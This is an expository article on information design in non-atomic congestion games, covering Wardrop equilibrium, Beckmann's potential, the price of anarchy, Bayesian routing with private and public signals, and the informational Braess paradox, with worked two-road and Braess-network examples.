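# Information design in congestion games: private route recommendations on a network whose state is uncertain

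## Selfish routing when road conditions are uncertain

Information design in congestion games, a subject in both game theory and transport engineering, studies what to tell drivers about road conditions to reduce their total travel time. The problem is complicated because drivers who learn that one road is slow move to another, which slows that road down. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, trace the problem to a 2017 paper by Das, Kamenica and Mirka and treat it as well established that more information can make traffic worse.

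Most of the theory comes from an older model in which drivers know the road conditions perfectly and still cause more congestion than necessary. Uncertainty is a fairly small addition to that model, but it changes the conclusions considerably.

### The routing game

In a non-atomic routing game, a continuum of drivers, each too small to affect congestion alone, choose routes through a network of one-way links. A fixed amount of traffic has to get from each origin to its destination. Write $f_e$ for the flow on link $e$, meaning the amount of traffic on it. The link's latency function $\ell_e(f_e)$ gives the time a driver needs to cross it at that flow, and this time never falls as the flow rises. A route takes as long as its links take together. The social cost is the total travel time of all drivers:

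$$C(f)=\sum_e f_e\,\ell_e(f_e).$$

The basic model assumes that nobody cancels a trip because the roads are full and that traffic on one street never delays traffic on a street that crosses it. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) describes extensions that cover both cases, but the basic model is enough to show the effects of information.

Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, proposed two criteria for how traffic divides among routes. Under the first, all routes in use take equally long, and no unused route would be faster. Under the second, the average journey time is as small as possible. Wardrop thought the first "quite a likely one in practice", since traffic should settle where no driver can gain by switching. The first is now called Wardrop equilibrium, and the second describes the social optimum. The equilibrium is most plausible when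 drivers have had a long time to adjust, so it fits daily commuters better than holiday traffic.

The standard illustration of the gap between the two goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which described carts splitting between two roads. McDonald (2013) reprints the passage in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*. Pigou gave no numbers and meant the example as an argument about industries with diminishing returns. He dropped it from the second edition, and transport economists revived it in the 1950s.

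*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives the usual numerical version of the example. One unit of traffic must choose between two roads. Road 1 takes one hour however many drivers use it, and road 2 takes $f_2$ hours, where $f_2$ is the amount of traffic on it. Road 2 is faster as long as anyone is on road 1, so in equilibrium everyone takes road 2 and the social cost is 1. If the traffic were split evenly, half the drivers would still take an hour and the other half would take thirty minutes, for a social cost of 3/4. No driver would be worse off, but the split cannot last because every driver on road 1 would rather be on road 2.

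### Potential, optimum and the price of anarchy

The equilibrium condition looks like a long list of inequalities, one for each pair of routes. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, replaced the list with a single minimisation problem, a step that Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, call an enormous advance. The equilibrium flow minimises a quantity known as Beckmann's potential:

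$$\Phi(f)=\sum_e\int_0^{f_e}\ell_e(s)\,ds.$$

Moving a very small amount of traffic from one route to another changes the potential by that amount times the difference between the two travel times. At the minimum, no such move lowers the potential, so no route in use can be slower than an alternative, which is Wardrop's condition. The potential is convex (bowl-shaped) because latencies never fall with flow, so a minimum exists and standard methods find it. If latencies strictly increase, the equilibrium flow on each link is also unique.

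In Pigou's example, the potential $(1-f_2)+f_2^2/2$ is lowest when all the traffic is on road 2, while the social cost $(1-f_2)+f_2^2$ is lowest at $f_2=1/2$. Drivers behave as if they were jointly minimising the potential, so their choices do not minimise the social cost.

Drivers ignore the delay they cause to others. One more driver on a link adds $\ell_e(f_e)+f_e\,\ell_e'(f_e)$ to the social cost. The first term is the driver's own travel time, and the second is the total delay to drivers already on the link. At the social optimum, all routes in use have the same marginal cost, rather than the same travel time (provided $f_e\,\ell_e(f_e)$ is convex). In Pigou's example, the marginal cost is $2f_2$ on road 2 and 1 on road 1, so the optimum puts half the traffic on each. Beckmann and colleagues proposed charging drivers the second term as a toll. A toll worth half an hour on road 2 would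 produce the even split. The aim of information design is to make a similar correction without tolls.

The price of anarchy is the largest ratio, over a class of networks, of equilibrium social cost to optimal social cost. In Pigou's network, the equilibrium cost is 1 and the optimal cost is 3/4, so the ratio is 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no network with affine latencies (a constant plus a multiple of the flow) has a higher ratio, whatever its size or layout.

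Correa and Stier-Moses give a short proof of the 4/3 bound. Let $f$ be the equilibrium flow and $f^*$ the optimal one. If travel times are held fixed at their equilibrium values, drivers are already on their fastest routes, so sending them along $f^*$ instead cannot reduce the total cost, and $C(f)\le\sum_e f^*_e\,\ell_e(f_e)$. The right-hand side equals $C(f^*)$ plus the sum over links of $f^*_e\,[\ell_e(f_e)-\ell_e(f^*_e)]$. If the latency of link $e$ has constant slope $a_e$, its term equals $a_e f^*_e(f_e-f^*_e)$, which is at most $a_e f_e^2/4$ and therefore at most a quarter of the link's share of the equilibrium cost. Summing over links gives $C(f)\le C(f^*)+C(f)/4$, so $C(f)\le\tfrac{4}{3}\,C(f^*)$.

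Without the restriction to affine latencies, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost has no upper limit. If road 2 in Pigou's example takes $f_2^{\,p}$ hours, the equilibrium cost stays at 1 while the optimal cost falls towards zero as $p$ grows.

The ratio of 4/3 also appears in Braess's paradox. One unit of traffic has two routes. Each consists of a link that always takes an hour and a link whose travel time in hours equals its flow, with the order reversed between the routes. The traffic splits evenly and everyone needs an hour and a half. Suppose a connecting road that takes no time is then added, so that drivers can use both congestible links and avoid both one-hour links. In the new equilibrium everyone does so and needs two hours, although the even split is still possible and optimal. Giving drivers extra information can also slow everyone down.

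### A random state and an informed planner

The network state is the random condition (an accident, weather, roadworks) that determines the latency functions on a given day. Ambrogio and colleagues represent it as a list $\theta$ with one number for each link, so the latency of link $e$ is $\ell_e(f_e,\theta_e)$. The numbers may be correlated, for example when a storm slows several roads at once. Drivers do not see the state, but they share a prior, which is a set of probabilities $p(\theta)$ for it.

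The flow can now differ from state to state, and the social cost is an average over states:

$$C(f)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_e f_e(\theta)\,\ell_e\big(f_e(\theta),\theta_e\big).$$

The social optimum is the best flow in each state, chosen as if a planner could see the state and assign every driver a route.

The planner in these models does see the state but can only send messages. Before the state is known, the planner commits to a signalling policy, an announced rule $\pi_m(\theta)$ that fixes what share of drivers receives message $m$ in state $\theta$. The commitment is a strong assumption, and the model leans on it, because drivers use the rule to work out what a message means. By Bayes' rule, a driver who receives message $m$ arrives at the posterior

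$$p(\theta\mid m)=\frac{\pi_m(\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi_m(\theta')\,p(\theta')}.$$

Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or blocked, and a message goes to 60% of drivers when it is open and to 30% when it is blocked. A driver who gets the message concludes that the bridge is open with probability 2/3.

When a message goes to only some drivers, the policy must specify how they are chosen. Ambrogio and colleagues require policies to be fair, meaning that any two drivers with the same origin and destination have the same chance of getting each message in each state. One way to do this is to place the drivers around a circle, rotate it by a random amount, and divide it into arcs whose lengths match the share of drivers who should get each message. Each driver's message is then random, but the share of drivers who get each message depends only on the state.

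In a Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium, no driver can lower their expected travel time by switching routes, given the message they received. As when the state is known, the equilibrium minimises Beckmann's potential $\Phi$, but now in expectation, over the ways in which the recipients of each message can divide themselves among routes. If latencies are strictly increasing, the resulting flow is unique, so each signalling policy has a single social cost by which it can be compared with others.

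Zhu and Savla (2020), in *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, distinguish public from private signalling policies. Under a public policy, all recipients see the same message, as on a motorway sign. Under a private policy, each driver gets a separate route recommendation, and the planner must ensure that following it is in the driver's interest (the obedience condition).

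Two public policies serve as benchmarks. Under no information, the planner sends the same message in every state. The posterior equals the prior, so drivers compare average travel times and the flow cannot vary with the state. Under full information, the message reveals the state, and traffic settles into an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium for that day's conditions. It seems natural to expect full information to perform better.

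### A two-road example

Ambrogio and colleagues give an example in which it does not. One unit of traffic chooses between two roads. Road 1 takes $f_1+2$. Road 2 takes $f_2+9/5+x$ in a slow state and $f_2+9/5-x$ in an equally likely fast state, where $x$, between 0 and 0.8, measures how uncertain road 2's travel time is.

With no information, drivers expect road 2 to take $f_2+9/5$. Setting $f_1+2=f_2+9/5$ with $f_1+f_2=1$ gives flows of 0.4 on road 1 and 0.6 on road 2. The expected travel time on both roads, and therefore the social cost, is 2.4.

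With full information, drivers equalise the actual travel times on the two roads. In the slow state the flows are $0.4+x/2$ on road 1 and $0.6-x/2$ on road 2, and every trip takes $2.4+x/2$. In the fast state the flows are $0.4-x/2$ and $0.6+x/2$, and every trip takes $2.4-x/2$. The average travel time is again 2.4, whatever $x$ is.

For the optimum, equalise marginal costs instead. In the slow state that means $2f_1+2=2f_2+9/5+x$, so the flow on road 1 is $0.45+x/4$. In the fast state it is $0.45-x/4$. The social cost comes to $2.395-x^2/8$. Here are all three for $x=0.6$:

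| | Flows on roads 1 and 2, slow state | Flows on roads 1 and 2, fast state | Cost, slow state | Cost, fast state | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 2.76 | 2.04 | 2.40 |
| Full information | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.9 | 2.70 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| Social optimum | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 2.68 | 2.02 | 2.35 |

Full information helps when road 2 is slow, because it sends drivers away, but hurts by exactly as much when road 2 is fast, because too many drivers crowd onto it. Uninformed drivers do not react to the state, while informed drivers react twice as strongly as they should, moving the flow on road 1 by $x/2$ instead of $x/4$. They overreact because each extra unit of flow adds 1 to a road's travel time but 2 to its marginal cost, so balancing marginal costs takes half as much movement as balancing travel times. The two errors are equally large and, because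 the cost is quadratic in the flow, increase it by the same amount.

The optimal travel time falls as $x$ grows, while the travel time under both extreme policies does not change. Steering drivers according to the state therefore saves more when uncertainty is greater. *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) makes the related observation that, on two parallel roads, a planner can reach the optimum more easily when the uncertain terms vary more. The saving in this example is modest, about 3.5% even at $x=0.8$, where the optimum is 2.315, because most of the travel time is a constant that no routing can remove.

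The planner also cannot achieve the optimal flows just by announcing them. With $x=0.6$ in the fast state, road 1 takes 2.3 and road 2 takes 1.9, so any driver on road 1 who knew the state would switch.

### Why revealing the state changes nothing on average

Ambrogio and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that the same tie occurs in any network where latencies are affine, the state affects only the constant term, and every route is used under both policies.

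In the full-information equilibrium, all routes between the same origin and destination are in use, so they all take the same time, $\lambda(\theta)$. The flows and the common time solve a system of linear equations in which $\theta$ appears only as an added constant, so $\lambda$ is a linear function of $\theta$ plus a constant. In the two-road example, adding $\lambda=f_1+\theta_1$ and $\lambda=f_2+\theta_2$ gives $\lambda=(1+\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$. Because $\lambda$ has this form, the expected travel time under full information is $\lambda$ at the average state. Each link's expected latency is also its latency at the average state, so drivers without information act as if that state were certain, and their expected travel time is the same.

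The argument fails when one road carries no traffic. If $x$ increases to 1 in the example, informed drivers all take road 2 in the fast state, and their travel time is 1.8. In the slow state it is 2.9, so their average is 2.35. The travel time for uninformed drivers is still 2.4, so full information is the better policy here.

Telling drivers the state can also reduce average travel time when the state changes how quickly a road congests. Suppose road 1 takes time $f_1$ and road 2 takes $f_2$ or $3f_2$ with equal probability, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the shares of traffic on each road. Uninformed drivers put two thirds of the traffic on road 1, and their average travel time is 2/3. Informed drivers take 1/2 in one state and 3/4 in the other, an average of 5/8. This is also the social optimum, because Roughgarden and Tardos point out that equilibrium and optimum coincide whenever every road's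 travel time is proportional to its traffic.

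## How unequal information among drivers changes equilibrium traffic

On real roads, some drivers follow a navigation app, some hear about an accident on the radio and some know nothing about the day's conditions. A signal that reaches only some drivers can affect its recipients, the other drivers and the total travel time in different directions, so it helps to consider each effect separately. For now, this section treats the signals as fixed rather than chosen by a planner.

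Transport economists questioned early on the common assumption that informing drivers must reduce congestion. *Does Providing Information to Drivers Reduce Traffic Congestion?* (De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey, 1991) models a morning rush hour in which commuters choose a departure time and one of two routes whose capacities vary at random. In its model, telling every driver the exact capacities lowers expected travel costs, but inaccurate information can be worse than none.

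Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016), in *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, point out that this early work mostly covered two extremes, a single informed driver and a fully informed population. They also describe an early simulation by Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan that covered the cases in between. Total travel cost was lowest when only some drivers had information, informed drivers' travel times rose as more drivers became informed, and uninformed drivers also benefited. All three patterns can occur in the routing game, though not always together.

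### Equilibrium with several signals

*Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2018) divides drivers into populations, one for each information service. Population $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of the traffic, and its members all see the signal $t_i$. The signals can be noisy and correlated with one another, and one service may be better at detecting accidents while another is better at predicting the weather. Drivers without a service form a population whose signal is independent of the state and the other signals. All drivers know the joint probability $P(\theta,t)$ of the state and the signals $t=(t_1,\dots,t_I)$, but each driver sees only their own population's signal.

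Let $q^i_r(t_i)$ be the amount of traffic that population $i$ puts on route $r$ after signal $t_i$. The flow on a link depends on what every population has heard:

$$f_e(t)=\sum_i\sum_{r\ni e}q^i_r(t_i).$$

In a Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium, drivers must calculate expected travel times over both the state and the signals that other populations received, because those signals determine where the others drive. An uninformed driver can't tell whether there is an accident on the main road, but knows that if there is one, the app users will have taken another route.

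The equilibrium again minimises an expected version of Beckmann's potential:

$$\Phi(q)=\sum_{\theta,t}P(\theta,t)\sum_e\int_0^{f_e(t)}\ell_e(z,\theta_e)\,dz.$$

The argument is the same as for a known state, except that the difference in expected travel times between two routes is multiplied by the probability of the signal. That probability is the same for every route, so it does not affect which route is best.

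With strictly increasing latencies, the link flows are again unique for each list of signals. The model does not always determine which drivers make up those flows, because two populations can sometimes swap routes without changing the traffic on any link. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2026) prove in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* that when latencies may stay flat as traffic grows, drivers' expected travel times are still the same in every equilibrium, whatever the signals are. They treat each combination of a population and a signal as a separate population in a game without uncertainty, where the standard results apply.

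Individual drivers may also share the roads with a fleet whose operator minimises the fleet's total travel time. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information* that the individual drivers still minimise an expected potential, given the fleet's routes.

### Two routes and one accident report

Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with two routes and one unit of traffic. Route 1 takes $20+f_1$ normally and $20+3f_1$ if there is an accident, which happens with probability 0.2. Route 2 always takes $20+2f_2$. A share $s$ of drivers knows whether there has been an accident, and the rest know only the probability.

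When $s$ is small, all the informed drivers take route 1 on normal days and route 2 on accident days. Let $u$ be the amount of uninformed traffic on route 1. The flow on route 1 is then $u+s$ on normal days and $u$ on accident days. Uninformed drivers use both routes, so they must expect both to take equally long:

$$0.8(u+s)+0.2\cdot 3u=0.8\cdot 2(1-u-s)+0.2\cdot 2(1-u).$$

This gives $u=(2-2.4s)/3.4$. Leaving out the 20 that every trip takes, the expected time is about $0.635+0.518s$ for informed drivers and $0.824-0.188s$ for uninformed ones. These times are equal at $s=4/15$, or about 27% of drivers.

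| Share informed | Flow on route 1, normal day | Flow on route 1, accident day | Time above 20, informed | Time above 20, uninformed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.635 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 0.1 | 0.618 | 0.518 | 0.687 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 0.2 | 0.647 | 0.447 | 0.739 | 0.786 | 0.776 |
| 4/15 or more | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.773 |

Every driver is better off than if nobody knew about accidents. The uninformed gain because the informed leave route 1 on the days when each car there causes the most delay. Until 4/15 of drivers are informed, each new subscriber slows existing subscribers but no one else. Beyond that share, both routes take equally long in each state, so additional subscribers have no reason to change the flows.

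The example is favourable to information. Both routes have the same fixed time and differ only in the part proportional to traffic, so the equilibrium in each state is also the social optimum. Even so, the total saving is about 0.05 on a trip of 20.8, because little of the trip time depends on congestion.

### The size at which the advantage disappears

Wu and colleagues prove that a similar pattern holds on any network, with any number of services. Suppose drivers move from one population to another while all other populations stay the same. A population cannot shift more traffic between routes in response to its signal than it has drivers. When a population is small enough, it reaches this limit, so the signal affects where all its members drive, and they travel faster than the other population. In a middle range, neither population is at its limit, both travel equally fast, and moving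 drivers between them leaves the link flows unchanged. If the other population becomes small enough, it has the advantage instead. Some of these ranges can be empty; in the accident example, the uninformed never have the advantage.

The size of the advantage comes from the potential. Let $\Psi$ be the lowest value of the potential for given population sizes, and let $C_i$ be the expected travel time in population $i$. Moving a small amount of traffic $\varepsilon$ from population $j$ to population $i$ changes $\Psi$ at the rate $C_i-C_j$, so the value of having signal $i$ instead of signal $j$ is

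$$C_j-C_i=-\frac{d\Psi}{d\varepsilon}.$$

Wu and colleagues show that $\Psi$ is convex in the population sizes. As population $i$ grows at the expense of population $j$, its advantage can therefore only shrink or stay the same.

They also prove that uninformed drivers are never faster than subscribers to any service, since a subscriber can always ignore the signal and drive like someone who has none. The same argument does not show that subscribers to an accurate service are at least as fast as subscribers to a less accurate one, because drivers cannot copy a response to a signal they do not see.

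In one of their examples, one population learns the correct state with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.6, and the two services make errors independently. In the equilibrium calculated from these numbers, the better-informed population is faster when it makes up less than about 17% of drivers. Between about 17% and 96%, the two populations are equally fast, and above 96% the better-informed population is slower. The few less-informed drivers then have a poor signal, but almost nobody else reacts to it, so they do not all end up on the same road as everyone else. Their advantage is at most about 0.3 on a trip of 25, which is too small to be a good reason to choose a worse app.

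These results depend on drivers interpreting their signals correctly. Liu and colleagues cite 1996 work by Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kaysi in which drivers reacted to current rather than predicted traffic, and some did worse than drivers with no information.

### When more subscribers make the total worse

In the accident example, total travel time stops falling at the point where informed drivers lose their advantage. Liu and colleagues study two routes, one prone to accidents and the other at least as long to drive when both are empty. They find that as the share of informed drivers rises, total travel time can stop falling before informed drivers lose their advantage. Between those two points, an uninformed driver would still gain by becoming informed, but that would raise total travel time.

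Their uninformed drivers know how often other drivers receive accident reports, but treat those reports as unrelated to whether an accident has happened. The gap between private and social benefit does not depend on this assumption, since it also appears with fully rational drivers in the earlier two-road example with $x=0.6$, where road 1 takes $f_1+2$ and road 2 takes $f_2+2.4$ or $f_2+1.2$ with equal probability.

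Suppose a share $s$ of drivers knows the state in that example. They all take road 1 when road 2 is slow, and road 2 when it is fast. Uninformed drivers adjust so that the average flow on road 1 stays at 0.4, and their expected travel time stays at 2.4 for any $s$ up to 0.6. Informed drivers average $2.1+s/2$. The average over all drivers is

$$s\left(2.1+\frac{s}{2}\right)+(1-s)\,2.4=2.4-0.3s+\frac{s^2}{2}.$$

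Average travel time is lowest at $s=0.3$, at 2.355, just above the social optimum of 2.35. Beyond that point, a new subscriber still saves time but adds more than that to the other subscribers' total travel time. At $s=0.6$, subscribing no longer saves time and everyone's average travel time is 2.4 again, which is why full information and no information tied in this example.

Uninformed drivers can also lose when others learn the state. Suppose road 1 takes $1+f_1$, while road 2 takes $2f_2$ on half of all days and 2 on the other half, regardless of traffic. If nobody knows which kind of day it is, traffic splits evenly and trips average 1.5. If a fifth of drivers find out, they take road 2 on the days when it takes $2f_2$ and road 1 on the others. Their average falls to 1.375, but the uninformed average rises to 1.55 and the overall average to 1.515. Once two thirds of drivers are informed,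 everyone averages 1.67, compared with 1.5 when nobody was informed.

The outcome differs from the accident example because the state affects congestion differently. Accidents make road 1 more sensitive to traffic, and informed drivers avoid it on those days, which helps the drivers still on it. Here, informed drivers crowd onto road 2 when extra traffic slows it down and leave it when leaving helps nobody. Predicting who gains from a signal therefore requires knowing both whether a state makes a road slower and how much delay an additional car causes in that state.

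Too many drivers may adopt an information service when they can choose their own. Wu and colleagues add a stage in which drivers pick a free service before they pick a route. In equilibrium, the shares that adopt each service are exactly the population sizes that minimise the potential $\Psi$, and all drivers expect the same travel time. These shares need not minimise social cost, because $\Psi$ measures something different. In the example where 30% adoption would be best, drivers keep joining until at least 60% have the signal and the whole saving is gone. In the example with the fixed delay, they keep joining until everyone is slower than before the service existed. If a planner can limit who receives information, choosing the best signals for a given participation rate becomes a separate design problem.

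### Learning about new routes

Navigation apps also tell drivers about roads they did not know. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, study this kind of information in a model with no random state. Each group of drivers knows some of the network's links and can use only routes made up of them. Drivers know exactly how long each of their routes takes and choose the fastest. Learning about a link gives a driver a new route, rather than changing how long the driver expects a familiar route to take, as learning about the state does.

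Acemoglu and colleagues say an informational Braess paradox occurs when one group of drivers learns about additional links, nobody else learns anything, and that group's equilibrium travel time rises. The ordinary Braess paradox is the special case with a single group, since opening a new road has the same effect as telling all drivers about an existing road that none of them knew about.

One of their examples has two links from the origin to a midpoint, two links from the midpoint to the destination, and a direct road that bypasses the midpoint. At flow $z$, the links take the following times:

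- Link A, from the origin to the midpoint, takes $z/2$.
- Link B, also from the origin to the midpoint, takes $z+3/4$.
- Link C, from the midpoint to the destination, takes $4z/3$.
- Link D, also from the midpoint to the destination, always takes 2.
- Link E, the direct road, takes $z$.

A large group of 3.25 units of traffic knows roads B, C and E, and a small group of 1 unit knows A, D and E. In equilibrium, the small group uses A and D, with a total travel time of $0.5+2=2.5$. The large group sends 0.75 units along B and C and 2.5 units along E, and the travel time on both routes is also 2.5.

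Now the large group learns about link A. At the old flows, A and C together would take only 1.5, so drivers from the large group move onto A. As A fills up, the small group leaves it for the direct road. In the new equilibrium, 1.5 units of the large group take A and C, and everyone else takes E. Both routes now take 2.75, so every driver's trip takes 10% longer, including the trips of those who learned about A. Link D, which could carry any amount of traffic without slowing down, is now empty. The loss comes from the whole group learning about A at once, and no individual driver in the group would be better off forgetting about A, because a single driver's choice has no effect on traffic.

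Whether this can happen depends on the layout of the network. In a linearly independent network, every route has at least one link that no other route uses. Parallel roads are the simplest case. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the paradox is impossible under all latencies and all divisions of knowledge if and only if the network consists of linearly independent networks joined end to end. Without the direct road E, the example would satisfy this condition, because it would be one pair of parallel roads followed by another.

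The proof is easiest to follow on parallel roads. Suppose the newly informed group becomes slower. Any group that became slower must previously have used only roads that also became slower, because it still knows its old roads and could have stayed on one that did not. A group that did not become slower cannot now be using a road that did, because that road already took at least as long as the group's old travel time. The roads that became slower therefore carry no more traffic in total than before, so at least one of them has no more traffic than it had. This is a contradiction, because a road cannot become slower without more traffic. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the argument to all linearly independent networks by induction on the number of links.

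A weaker condition is enough when one group learns the whole network and every other group already knows it. The paradox is then impossible if and only if the network is series-parallel, meaning that no two routes use the same link in opposite directions. The same condition also rules out the ordinary Braess paradox. The five-link example is series-parallel, and the paradox occurs there only because the small group's knowledge remains incomplete.

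Acemoglu and colleagues expect few real road networks to meet the stricter condition, and conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. That conclusion is fair, but their theorem does not show that the paradox is common. They prove only that every network that fails the condition has some combination of latencies and knowledge that produces the paradox. How often real traffic comes close to such a combination is an empirical question. They also prove that incomplete knowledge of routes does not worsen the worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost.

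Learning the state can harm drivers even on a network that meets the condition. The example with the fixed delay has just two parallel roads, so telling a group of drivers about a new road there could never slow that group down. But telling all drivers what kind of day it is raises their average travel time from 1.5 to 1.67.

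## Public signals: what can be gained by telling everyone the same thing

There are many policies between full information and no information. For example, a radio station could warn of an accident whenever there is one and also on some days when there is none, so drivers who hear a warning would think an accident more likely but not certain. If all drivers hear the same broadcast and know the station's policy, they all draw the same conclusion, which makes public signals simpler to analyse than signals that differ between populations. *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* notes that a planner can signal "no incident" by broadcasting nothing.

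### How a message splits the prior

Suppose every driver hears the same message and arrives at the posterior $\mu$. They all compare routes by the same average latencies,

$$\ell_e^{\mu}(f_e)=\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\ell_e(f_e,\theta),$$

so traffic settles into the ordinary Wardrop equilibrium for those latencies. Write $V(\mu)$ for the social cost of that equilibrium. If message $m$ occurs with probability $P(m)$ and leads to the posterior $\mu_m$, the policy as a whole costs $\sum_m P(m)\,V(\mu_m)$.

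A message cannot change how often each state occurs, so the posteriors must average to the prior:

$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mu_m(\theta)=p(\theta)\quad\text{for every state }\theta.$$

The planner can produce any set of posteriors that meets this condition by sending message $m$ in state $\theta$ with probability $P(m)\,\mu_m(\theta)/p(\theta)$. The planner's problem is therefore to split the prior into posteriors that make the average of $V$ as low as possible. This approach comes from Bayesian persuasion, a theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011.

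With two states, the posterior is a single number between 0 and 1, so $V$ can be drawn as a curve. The cost under silence is the height of the curve at the prior. The cost of a signal with two messages is the height, at the prior, of the straight line connecting the points on the curve at the two posteriors. For full information, this line connects the two ends of the curve. If the curve is concave, every such line runs below it, and full information is best. If it is convex, silence is best. If it is straight, no public signal changes the cost.

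All three shapes appeared earlier. In the table, $\mu$ is the probability of the second state listed for road 2, and the prior is 1/2.

| Road 1 | Road 2 | $V(\mu)$ | Shape | No information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $f_2$ or $3f_2$ | $1-\frac{1}{2+2\mu}$ | Arched | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| $f_1+2$ | $f_2+1.2$ or $f_2+2.4$ | $2.1+0.6\mu$ | Straight | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| $1+f_1$ | $2f_2$ or 2 | $1+\frac{1}{3-2\mu}$ | Sagging | 1.5 | 1.667 |

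A curve can also be concave in one part and convex in another, and then it may be best to reveal the state only some of the time. An example is the Braess network with its connecting road and two fixed links that take 1.25 hours each. The connecting road takes no time when it is open and 1.5 hours when it is blocked, which happens on a quarter of days. Drivers without information need 2.125 hours on average. With full information, they all use the connecting road when it is open, which takes them 2 hours, and avoid it when it is blocked, which takes them 1.75 hours. Their average is then 1.9375 hours.

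Now suppose the planner issues a warning on every blocked day and also on a third of the open days. Drivers then hear a warning on half of all days, and each time they think the road is as likely to be blocked as open. They expect the road to take 45 minutes, so they avoid it, and their trips take 1.75 hours. On the remaining days trips take 2 hours, so the average is 1.875 hours, which is better than either extreme. The extra warnings help because this road slows everyone down when it is open.

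### Two networks where announcements change nothing

Das, Kamenica and Mirka, in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, work through two networks in which every public signal has the same cost.

Their first network resembles Pigou's. The travel time on a wide highway is 0 without roadworks and 1 with them, however many drivers use it, and the two states are equally likely. The travel time on a second road is $\tfrac13+2s$, where $s$ is the share of drivers on it. When the highway is clear, everyone takes it, both at the social optimum and when drivers are fully informed. When there are roadworks, a sixth of drivers take the second road at the optimum, but a third take it if they are fully informed. Both roads then take 1, so switching saves nobody any time.

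Giving drivers partial information does no better. If they think roadworks have probability $\mu$, the expected travel time on the highway is $\mu$. Either everyone takes the highway, or enough drivers switch to the second road to make it equally slow. The average travel time is $\mu$ in both cases, so its graph against $\mu$ is a straight line.

The second network is Braess's, where the state affects how quickly two links congest. Those links take $\omega$ times their flow, where $\omega$ is 1 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the fixed links still take 1. Fully informed drivers all use the connecting road when $\omega=1$, and only a seventh of them do when $\omega=1.75$, but the trip takes 2 in both states. While drivers use all three routes, a congestible link must take as long as the fixed link it replaces. Each congestible link therefore settles at 1 whatever drivers believe about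 $\omega$, and every route takes 2.

| | Pigou-like network | Braess-like network |
|---|---|---|
| Any public signal, including silence and full information | 0.5 | 2 |
| Best private signal | 0.472 | 1.905 |
| Social optimum | 0.472 | 1.6875 |

Private signals do better than public ones because the planner can send different drivers along different routes on the same day. Ambrogio and colleagues say they concentrate on private signals because public information is known to be inefficient.

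Public signals are useless in the two examples but not in general, as the arched curve in the earlier table shows. They also have practical advantages. A driver who checks a second phone learns nothing new from a public signal, but would learn more if each phone received a separate private signal. Das and colleagues add that public signals raise no fairness concerns. This is true of expected travel times, which are equal on all routes in use after any message, but actual times can still differ. In the Pigou-like network without information, for example, drivers on the second road always need 0.5, while those on the highway need either 0 or 1.

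### When full information is the best public signal

*Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (Svenja Griesbach, Martin Hoefer, Max Klimm and Tim Koglin, 2022) shows that a network's structure alone can determine whether revealing the full state is always an optimal public signal. In the model, all drivers share one origin and one destination, latencies are affine, and the state affects only the constant terms. Full information is then an optimal public signal for all such latencies and all priors if and only if the network is series-parallel, meaning that it can be built from single links by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side.

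Their proof keeps track of which routes are in use, but there is also a direct way to see why full information is optimal on these networks. Consider the travel time $\lambda$ through one piece of the network, as a function of the traffic $d$ that enters it and the constants $b$ of its links. The argument shows that $\lambda$ is always concave in $d$ and $b$ together:

- For a single link, $\lambda=ad+b$, which is linear and therefore concave.
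- For two pieces joined end to end, the travel times add up, and the sum of concave functions is concave.
- For two pieces side by side, let $D(\lambda,b)$ be the traffic that a piece carries when its travel time is $\lambda$. Travel time is concave in $d$ and $b$ exactly when $D$ is convex in $\lambda$ and $b$. The traffic on the two pieces adds up, and the sum of convex functions is convex, so the travel time through the combined piece is again concave.

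The average constants are linear in the posterior, so $V$ is concave on a series-parallel network. Revealing the state is therefore the best public signal for any prior.

All other networks contain some version of the Braess layout, and there the curve can dip, so that full information leads to a higher expected cost than no information. *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* gives an example in which the expected cost is 7/4 with full information and 3/2 with none. The original Braess network gives the same costs if the connecting road takes either no time or an hour, with equal probability. Uninformed drivers expect it to take half an hour, which is just enough to keep them off it.

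The route-based approach also gives a way to compute the best signal on such networks. As long as the same routes stay in use, the equilibrium conditions are linear equations, and the posterior affects only their constants. $V$ is therefore piecewise linear, with one piece for each set of routes in use. If two messages lead drivers to use the same set of routes, the planner can merge them without changing the average cost, so an optimal policy needs at most one message for each set.

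In the example with the extra warnings, drivers use only the connecting route when they believe the probability of a blockage is below 1/6, all three routes when it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and only the two outer routes when it is 1/2 or higher. The best policy avoids the middle range by splitting the prior of 1/4 into posteriors of 0 and 1/2.

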